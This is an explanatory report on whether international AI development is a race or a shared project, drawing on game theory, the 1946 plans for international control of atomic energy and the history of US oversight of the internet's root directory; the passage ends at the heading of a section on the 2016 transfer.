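# AI as a shared human project or a race for dominance: ten cases in international AI development

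## Two ways of describing AI development

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, companies and scholars describe this work in two competing ways. Some call it a race between states in which the winner gains a lasting advantage. Others see a project whose risks and benefits everyone shares, and which countries should therefore manage, or even carry out, together. The choice of description affects policy. A government that sees a race looks for ways to speed up its own development and slow its rivals, while one that sees a common danger looks for other countries to work with.

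Both descriptions appeared within one week of November 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department extended its export controls (government limits on selling specified goods abroad) to chips in third countries. Anyone who sends advanced American chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power now needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Three days later President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi asked that AI remain under human control. Yet on 20 November Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting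 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Someone who sees AI development as a race would consider the rule the important event of that week, and the talks harmless as long as the American lead stayed intact. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, presented it as a way to stop foreign buyers from getting around existing restrictions. Someone who sees a shared project would give more weight to the talks, because the two leading powers had acknowledged a common danger, and would see the rule as a new source of friction. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade scholar, expressed roughly this view in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

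Members of the Trump administration held both views at once. At the same press conference, Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general; elsewhere, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In an interview that day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated the race as separate from the agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

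### The two frames as arguments

A frame is a description of a situation that selects what counts as the problem, who the parties are and which actions make sense. The race frame is the view that AI development is a contest between states in which being first brings lasting advantage. As an argument it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will bring great economic and military power.
2. The first country to have it can turn a short lead into a lasting one.
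3. A rival is close enough behind to come first, and a world in which it did would be dangerous.
4. Nobody can rely on that rival to keep a promise to slow down.
5. The government should therefore help its own developers to go faster, deny the rival chips and know-how, and avoid rules that would cost it the lead.

In the shared-project frame, AI's risks and benefits are common to humanity, and countries should manage them, or even produce the technology, jointly:

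1. The gravest harms cross borders. They include misuse, accidents and loss of control, the outcome in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.
2. A country can therefore suffer from a system that it did not build and had no power to regulate.
3. Developers who fear that a competitor will overtake them spend less time on safety.
4. Governments should therefore agree on limits, share safety research and benefits, and perhaps build the most powerful systems together.

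A person can accept much of both lists. The two descriptions conflict mainly over whether being first protects anyone. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that it does, calling the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. But a lead gives no protection if the leader's own system fails, and if hurrying to stay ahead makes that failure more likely, winning may be worth very little. An advocate of racing can grant all this and still prefer a fairly careful leader to a careless one. The dispute therefore depends on how likely loss of control is and how bad the rival's victory would be, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other.

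### Which parts of AI are public goods

Supporters of the shared-project frame often borrow a term from economics and call AI, or its safety, a global public good. Such a good benefits people in all countries, nobody can easily be excluded from it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the standard test, which uses two yes-or-no questions to sort goods into four kinds. The examples in the fourth column come from that paper, and the last column applies the test to parts of AI.

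| Kind of good | Does one user's benefit use it up? | Can its holder shut others out? | Example | Part of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | Cross-border oil reserve | Advanced chips |
| Club good | No | Yes | Satellite networks | Closed model weights |
| Common good | Yes | No | Ocean fish stocks | No clear case |
| Public good | No | No | Stable climate | Published safety knowledge |

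Chips fail both tests of a public good. Two laboratories cannot each use all of the same chip at the same time, and the American controls show that a government can keep a buyer from getting chips. Model weights, the numbers that a system acquires in training and that make it work, can be copied without affecting the original, but a company can exclude everyone else by keeping them on its own servers. In this case the company, rather than the government, restricts access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed an earlier American export control on weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. Weights that a company publishes pass both tests, since anyone can download them. But they may not be beneficial if attackers can download them too, and running a large model still takes chips.

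Safety knowledge best fits the idea of a public good, provided somebody publishes it. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every other laboratory can use the method and the first still has it. But Blomquist and colleagues find that some safety work also makes systems more capable, and some requires very capable systems to carry out. A government that fears its rival therefore has a reason to keep even safety findings within its borders.

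As a public good, AI safety may be undersupplied. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company bears the whole cost of its safety work while the benefit spreads to everyone, so each company or country is tempted to wait for the others to pay. This is the usual argument for public funding and common rules. However, an actor with enough to gain may supply a public good by itself, whatever the others do. A leading state could set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and protect other countries too. The same paper warns that such unilateral decisions may provoke more racing. Calling safety a public good therefore does not by itself refute the race frame, since a leader might provide it while racing.

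### Lasting leads and the security dilemma

In the strong version of the race frame's second premise, the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Ordinary technological leads are rarely that large. The argument that AI is different rests on how fast it could improve. If, for illustration, the capability of AI systems doubled every twelve months, a country six months ahead would have systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI took over AI research and capability doubled every month, the same six-month lead would make its systems 64 times as capable. The argument also depends on two assumptions, either of which may be false: that the rival cannot catch up by copying, hiring or stealing, and that capability turns quickly into power over other states.

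Fear can drive a race even where no such prize exists. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Washington describes its chip controls as protection. China's Commerce Ministry answered the November rule with a threat of countermeasures, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing had to stop a "spiral" of further export controls. Beijing had a way to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that same month. Yet China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

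The concept applies only if both sides mainly want safety. A state whose rival wants to dominate faces no dilemma, and holding back would be a mistake. Game theory makes it possible to state the difference exactly.

### Two games that look alike

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, can each cooperate, meaning that they keep to agreed limits on AI, or race. The tables below use invented payoffs. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

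In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation:

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by cooperating. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by cooperating. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would have got if both had cooperated.

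In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and defects only from distrust:

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change is the payoff for racing alone, which has dropped from 5 to 3. A's best choice now depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B cooperating. Cooperating gives A an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, *p* would have to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability.

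For this reason, the two games call for different policies. Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that fully trusts its rival still gains by cheating. An agreement has to penalize cheating. Suppose it fines any country caught racing, so that the expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. An expected fine above 1 lowers the payoff for racing alone below 4, which turns the game into a stag hunt. An expected fine above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does. In the stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat a partner who cooperates, but each lacks confidence that the other will cooperate. Inspections or open laboratories that raise *p* from one half to three quarters are enough to change the decision without any punishment. Verification, which means checking that the other parties keep an agreement, is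 useful in both games, but in the prisoner's dilemma it has to lead to a penalty.

Much of the argument over AI is about whether that number is 5 or 3. A decisive strategic advantage would raise it, while a serious chance that the winner loses control of its own system would lower it. Formal models of AI races add more competitors and a risk of disaster, but even in this small version, two governments that both want a good outcome can end up racing because one of them misjudges the payoffs.

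### Whether talk of a race creates one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates two sets of dangers that people tend to confuse: those of an actual race to build powerful AI and those of describing AI development as a race. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it can raise the risk of conflict. The race narrative can do damage earlier, by shaping how governments and researchers approach the technology before anyone has committed to racing. The paper also explores other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

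The following year, the Center for a New American Security in Washington similarly argued that the perception of a race would prompt every country to rush unsafe systems into use, and that this endangered each country more than falling behind (CNAS 2019). The piece dismissed fears of a robot uprising and attributed the threat to people. So one can object to describing AI development as a race without believing that AI will escape control.

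*Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays published in June 2026 by the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argued that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the collection and was formerly head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, explained how this happens in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She said that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act on that belief, and because nobody knows where the finish line is, they will never slow down or help anyone else. The war historian Lawrence Freedman added that domestic pressure can lock states into competition as firmly as real geopolitical need.

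The stag hunt shows that rhetoric could be self-fulfilling. With *p* at 70 per cent, A cooperates. If a few hostile speeches lower *p* to 60 per cent, A races, and B, which watches A, follows, although only their expectations of each other have changed. In the prisoner's dilemma the speeches make no difference, since both countries would have raced without them. The claim about self-fulfilling rhetoric is therefore only as strong as the claim that the countries are in a stag hunt. It is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what Washington and Beijing would have done if their politicians had spoken differently.

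Politicians may speak of a race because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real shifts, including competition between research groups for scarce talent and China's declared ambition to lead. Harding herself regards competition between nations over AI as inevitable. Another contributor to the Bennett School of Public Policy collection, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro, warned that middle powers can lose influence if they grow complacent about technological change.

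This reply is right about the rivalry, which is visible in budgets and export rules. It gives less support to the premise that the first country to arrive keeps its advantage, which is a forecast. Harding rejects that forecast outright because she sees no point after which a nation could be said to have "won". The shared-project frame also rests on an unproven premise, that rivals would keep an agreement if they made one. Both frames can serve national interests, since a country that leads has reason to dislike limits and one that is behind may welcome limits that hold the leader back. Bessent said Chinese chips were probably many years behind American ones in the same week that Xi was asking for cooperation. These interests don't make either man's argument wrong, but they give each side reason to want more than the other's word.

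### Four questions

Whether a situation is closer to a race or a common project depends on the facts of each case. Four questions help identify those facts, and they apply equally to the 1946 American plan for international ownership of atomic energy and to the talks in Shenzhen.

A country with a wide lead can pause for safety or refuse any bargain without losing that lead. When the lead is narrow, each delay looks dangerous, but the leader may also be more willing to accept limits that bind both sides.

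Which of the two payoff tables applies depends largely on what each party stood to lose if another won, since losing sales is different from losing independence. What the parties believed at the time matters as much as what turned out to be true.

Inspectors can count large installations more easily than they can find out what a research team is doing with its computers. If nobody can check whether the parties to an agreement are keeping their promises, each side has to rely on trust for its safety.

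In each case, it matters who paid and who controlled the result. People are tempted to let others pay for public goods, and whoever does pay tends to want control in return. If one government funds and directs an international laboratory, the other members may have little more say than they had as outsiders.

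## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international authority took control of the world's uranium and of every plant that could make bomb material. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and made its own offer, which the United States rejected. The episode is a rare case in which influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up a technological monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies it for lessons about AI and other new technologies.

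In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were more destructive than any before them, that no adequate defence existed and that no country could keep a monopoly. Two months later the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To prepare the American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its most senior officials, which enlisted a panel of five consultants. David Lilienthal led the panel and also chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity agency. Its leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. The department published the panel's plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

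### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. Each country would keep its own mines and reactors, promise not to build bombs and let inspectors in. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected this system as a main safeguard.

Part of the trouble was technical. The plutonium a reactor makes for power stations can also be used in bombs, so peaceful and military programmes look the same for much of their development, and inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. The panel cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research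 of their own would also miss new methods, because they wouldn't know what kind of factory to look for.

The panel gave more weight to the political problem. If rival states may legally run dangerous plants, each will suspect the other of diverting material, and that suspicion is a reason to start a secret programme. More inspectors would not end this security dilemma, because the plants that cause the suspicion would still be there.

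### An authority that owned the mines

Under the panel's plan, states and their citizens would lose the legal right to take the main steps towards a bomb: obtaining uranium or thorium, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, and working on the weapon itself. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would do all of this instead. It would own or lease the deposits, run the refineries and large reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives.

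This would make cheating much easier to recognize. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would not have to find out where the ore was going, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light" on which other states could act at once. Some inspection would remain, but the Authority's own geologists and engineers would do much of it in the course of their work.

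Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were few, so the Authority would have a limited number of places to watch. The panel left safer work to countries and companies under licence. This work included radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel. The panel believed nobody could use this fuel in a bomb without a large separation effort.

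The panel was wrong about denatured fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing of this kind is not technically possible, so the line between what a country could safely run and what it could not was less firm than the panel thought. Within two weeks of the report's publication, the general who had run the wartime bomb project called scientists together to examine doubts about denaturing, as the State Department (1946) announced in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

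A government might also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and United Nations guards could do little to stop it. The panel proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized its share, the others would have similar facilities at home. This would leave the main powers roughly equal if the system collapsed, but it would also put dangerous plants in countries that had never had them.

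### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because he was acceptable to Congress and conservatives. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the Authority but left more room for private companies in mining and refining. His main addition was that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such penalties. Baruch demanded that they give up that right on this subject, telling the delegates that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

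Baruch's reason was that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. So the Acheson-Lilienthal design gave a clearer warning but could leave less time to respond.

The public dispute came to focus on Baruch's clause abolishing the veto, which delegates privately called "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the clause was worth fighting over, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, and abolishing the veto would not have made that threat easier to carry out.

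Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would agree not to make or use atomic bombs and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish offenders under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In late July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a New Zealand press report, Gromyko added that the Council could impose sanctions, but he said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier bans that had failed. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, but all the major states had continued to research both.

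| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them | The Authority controls supply; companies may mine | National governments keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | National governments keep them |
| American bombs | Given up late, date left open | Given up once controls and penalties work | Destroyed within three months |
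| Punishment | Other states act, alone or together | Penalties fixed by treaty, no veto | National courts; Security Council with veto |

### Who would go first

Under both American texts, the United States would have surrendered its bombs near the end of the process. The consultants would have let it keep making them even after the Authority opened. Under Baruch's version, the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). One of the Authority's first tasks was to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while American factories were still producing weapons.

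Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little.

Gromyko's proposal reversed the order. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had established what the Soviet Union was building.

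In either payoff table, a country does worst when it keeps an agreement while the other side races. Baruch's sequence put most of that risk on the Soviet Union, and Gromyko's put most of it on the United States. The two countries could have shared the risk by alternating smaller steps, but their concessions were hard to match. Once a country revealed where its mines were, it could not take the information back, but the United States could have rebuilt the bombs it destroyed, because it would still have had the people and plants that made them.

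American officials still had a reason to refuse, because their army was demobilizing and they counted on the bomb to offset the Soviet troops in Europe. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find targets for an American attack. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American planners had immense difficulty choosing sites to attack in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and that several American generals favoured a preventive strike. An honest survey of Soviet mines and plants would have supplied much of the missing information.

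### The bomb programmes during the talks

Neither side stopped work on atomic weapons while its diplomats negotiated. On 1 and 25 July 1946, the American military exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The tests were consistent with Baruch's plan, which let the United States keep making bombs until controls were working, but they also made it easy to doubt that the United States meant to give them up.

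Stalin had fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945. His scientists had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist Britain had sent to work on the American project. According to an account published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Soviet programme's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, drew up requests for technical information, and only he and a few colleagues could judge what came back. Soviet scientists also learned from an official American history of the bomb, which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies.

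Opinions differed on how long the American lead would last. In September 1944 two of the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel expected the position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Many officials were more confident because they thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to process it. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would hold until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The officials who overestimated the lead had seen little reason to concede much for an agreement, because they expected to stay ahead without one.

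Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none to adopt its report, including his ban on the veto, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the US Energy Department, the plan was dead by early 1947, although token debate went on into 1948.

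### Why the talks failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is that its terms were bad. Baruch's demands on the veto and on punishment were harsher than those in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and Wallace's complaint about the sequence of stages was justified. Looser terms were possible, since a State Department plan of December 1945 would have let the parties begin a new stage before finishing the last. But removing Baruch's additions would have left the hardest points in place, because the Acheson-Lilienthal report also dealt with the American bombs only at a late stage and required foreign geologists on Soviet soil.

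There is also good evidence of bad faith. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up what hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch took care that the Soviet Union would get the blame. Historians think Moscow put forward Gromyko's proposal without expecting Washington to accept it. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Their close attention does not show that they wanted one, because governments also manage propaganda closely.

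A third view is that no deal would have been acceptable to both sides. A bargain was possible only if the access to Soviet territory that the United States needed, to be sure it would not miss a secret programme, was no greater than the Soviet Union could tolerate before the access itself endangered it. Zaidi and Dafoe, who take the idea from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme in 1946 that would have met this condition. The United States had to search a vast closed country, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors altogether. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any control body, and one of Gromyko's scientific advisers predicted that it would in reality be American.

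The third view fits the record best. It explains why even a sincerely drafted plan failed, and why both governments drifted into propaganda once they saw no acceptable bargain. It is still an inference, because Washington never offered to give up anything substantial at the start, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

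Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This remark supports reading the case either as a prisoner's dilemma, in which Stalin wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, or as something closer to a stag hunt, in which Stalin wanted it because he was sure Truman would keep his.

### Inspection after all

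The General Assembly dissolved the Commission in 1952. Five years later, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei's blog essay on the lessons for AI, describes the IAEA as a much weaker body that carried out "partial measures". The agency has no monopoly on mines or reactors. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks governments' records of nuclear material to detect whether any is missing.

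The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made those checks part of a bargain. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspection. In return, it gets a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

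This was close to the arrangement the 1946 panel had rejected, in which nations kept the dangerous plants and inspectors checked them. Iraq later did what the panel had feared. As a member of the treaty, it admitted inspectors to its declared sites while running a secret enrichment programme that was discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA has since sought wider rights of access. Yet the panel was too pessimistic about the overall result. Nine states are known or believed to have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them. Inspection is only part of the reason, since many governments relied on an ally's protection or did not want the expense.

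The superpowers could agree in 1968 because the treaty did not require either of them to disarm first. Both had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty also came late, after the number of nuclear bombs had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Developers need very large numbers of them to train the most capable models, and few factories can make them, so governments can restrict the supply. But chips also have many harmless uses, and what a data centre is computing depends on its software. An inspector there would have the same problem as the 1946 inspector at a reactor, who could see the plant but had to guess its purpose. To get a "red light" for AI, governments would have to reserve all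 data centres above a certain size for an international body, so that any other data centre of that size would itself be a violation. Some modern proposals for a joint AI project include steps towards this.

Such a limit would be hard to keep up to date. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and the 1946 panel could expect uranium to remain essential for years. But better training methods let AI developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a limit that is safe one year might be too high the next.

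Ownership of the technology is also different. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the plants and the secrets, and could offer them to an international authority. Private companies now do most of the work on AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to advance the science whatever governments do. A government that signed an AI version of the Baruch Plan would first have to buy, seize or strictly regulate its own industry. (Those who want a Manhattan Project for AI would also bring that work under the state, but for a different purpose.) It would also be giving up more, because businesses worldwide already use AI, whereas atomic power was still a hope in 1946.

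AI development is also harder for outsiders to observe than nuclear weapons development. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, and other states can detect a nuclear test from far away. A training run produces a file, which a thief might copy without the owner noticing. Baruch feared that a state that seized a plant would have a bomb within a year, whereas a state that stole a model's weights could use them as soon as it had enough chips to run them. Distributing copies among member countries would be an easy way to create the strategic balance of the 1946 plan, but each copy would add another opportunity for theft.

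All this makes an AI agreement harder to enforce than an atomic one, but governments may have more reason to want it. The American government of 1946 had little reason to fear losing control of its bombs, since a bomb does not act on its own. The leading country in AI could lose control of its own system, which would give rivals a common interest that Truman and Stalin lacked. However, this danger is harder to demonstrate in advance. Zaidi and Dafoe also see a stronger incentive to race, because more bombs add little to a state's security once it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, while they see no comparable point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

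They also thought in 2021 that the great powers were less opposed to each other than they had been in 1946. The chip controls of November 2026 and China's threat to retaliate make that judgment harder to rely on.

Others draw different lessons for AI from the case. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, takes the failure as a sign that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, and argues that in arms control the sacrifice is largely symbolic. For the Soviet Union in 1946 the sacrifice would have been real, because it would have had to show its mines and plants to the only country with atomic bombs. Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports that view, but governments signed it only after more than twenty years of arms racing. A similar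 delay with AI would be much more dangerous if developers could lose control of their systems in the meantime.

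## How control of the internet's address system left the US government

Until 2016 the US government had final approval over changes to the internet's central directory, the list that lets a computer anywhere find a site by its name. On 1 October of that year it let a contract expire, and a private nonprofit corporation in California continued managing the directory without government oversight. The leading state gave up its control in this case, whereas the talks of 1946 had left the American atomic monopoly intact. China and Russia used the same directory before and after the change.

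### Why there is only one root

Computers on the internet find each other by number, but people prefer names, so the domain name system translates names into numbers. The root zone, at the top of this system, lists every ending a name can have, such as .com, .org or .fr, and the location of the directory for each. A computer looking for a .org site first queries a root server for the location of the .org directory, then queries that directory about the particular name, which leads it to the site's number. A central body hands out the numbers in blocks to regional registries, which pass smaller blocks on to internet providers, so that no two networks use the same address.

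If two organizations ran competing roots, each could assign the same ending to a different directory. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers, warned in *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) that two people who clicked on the same link might then reach different sites. The board concluded that a global network needs a single root. But it also noted that whoever runs the software that looks up names chooses which root servers to consult. The organization that runs the root therefore has authority only as long as the people who run that software keep choosing its servers.

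An individual name is a private good, but the common directory, which anyone can consult, is much closer to a public good.

### From Postel's list to ICANN

For most of the internet's early history, one engineer, Jon Postel, kept its address lists. He began as a graduate student in Los Angeles, working under a contract with the Pentagon's research agency, and continued after he moved to another university. His role came to be called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), although it was not an organization. From the end of 1992, the company Network Solutions registered names ending in .com, .org and .net under an agreement with another US agency. It also ran the main root server, which sent its changes to the other twelve every day.

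In January 1998, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, Postel redirected eight of the root servers to take their data from IANA instead of Network Solutions. He called it a test. Tech Monitor reported at the time that he had told neither the company nor the government, and some people thought he was trying to hijack the internet. The arrangement was so informal that a respected engineer could redirect most of the root servers without permission, on a network that businesses were coming to depend on.

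The government already wanted to give up control. In 1997 President Bill Clinton had told the Commerce Department to privatize the system, and in June 1998 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published its policy, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses*. The policy called for change because Network Solutions had no competitors, trademark owners were fighting over names, and a growing share of users lived outside the United States and wanted a say. The agency proposed a new private nonprofit corporation with a board from around the world. Neither governments "acting as sovereigns" nor intergovernmental organizations would take part in managing names and numbers, though each country would keep authority over its own domain ending. The United States would withdraw by 30 September 2000.

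IANA submitted the proposal for the new corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), on 2 October 1998, and Postel died later that month. The Commerce Department gave ICANN a contract to run the system but kept its authority to approve changes to the root zone.

ICANN's early years gave Washington a reason to keep that power. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who took part in many of the disputes, described those years in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. Critics asked who could hold the board to account, and the Commerce Department insisted on elected members. After an election brought several critics onto the board, the other members isolated them, and ICANN later abolished the elections. In 2002, long after the September 2000 deadline, ICANN's president, Stuart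 Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it, Mueller recalled in a conference speech, *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (Internet Governance Project, 2024).

### Three claims to authority

Other governments complained that the United States had a power no other country shared, and that a private corporation was making public policy for a network everyone used. An American withdrawal would answer the first complaint but strengthen the second.

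Supporters of American stewardship replied that the United States had invented the network, paid for its early development and left it largely free. According to Georgia Tech, they saw a duty to shield the internet from interference by China, Russia and Iran. On this view, an unprotected institution would eventually fall under the influence of governments that wanted censorship, which would be much worse than the unfairness of American control.

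China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the states that wanted intergovernmental control, under the United Nations or its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They argued that sovereign states are equal, and that governments, which answer for their citizens' communications, should not have to accept decisions about a vital network from a California nonprofit and ultimately from one foreign government. Mueller says that many states, including some that were not authoritarian, doubted that internet users and engineers should govern themselves.

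The third position was multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make rules together. Its supporters argued that the people who build and use the network understand it best, and that no state can easily take control of a body in which it is one of many participants. At ICANN, governments only advise the board. Mueller supports this arrangement but dislikes the word "multistakeholder", because an organization can consult stakeholders without letting them decide anything. He also concedes that taking part requires time and money, which gives an advantage to businesses that profit from the rules.

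Supporters of the three positions clashed at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Tunis text defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". Supporters of ICANN could cite the inclusion of the private sector and civil society, while supporters of state control could cite the separate roles, which they took to reserve public policy for governments. The summit did not change the American contract with ICANN. It did lead to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that discusses policy but makes no binding rules.

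Seven years later, at an ITU conference in Dubai, governments tried to revise the treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and 87 other countries signed the new text, but 55 countries, including the United States and most of its European allies, did not. American diplomats had opposed any increase in government control of the internet, and other delegations kept pointing out that the US government already controlled its root. Mueller thinks this embarrassment helped persuade the Obama administration to keep the 1998 promise.

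In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how extensively the agency was monitoring communications around the world. American oversight of ICANN had nothing to do with the monitoring, as Mueller acknowledges, but the disclosures made it much harder to present the United States as a neutral guardian of the internet.

### The transfer of 2016

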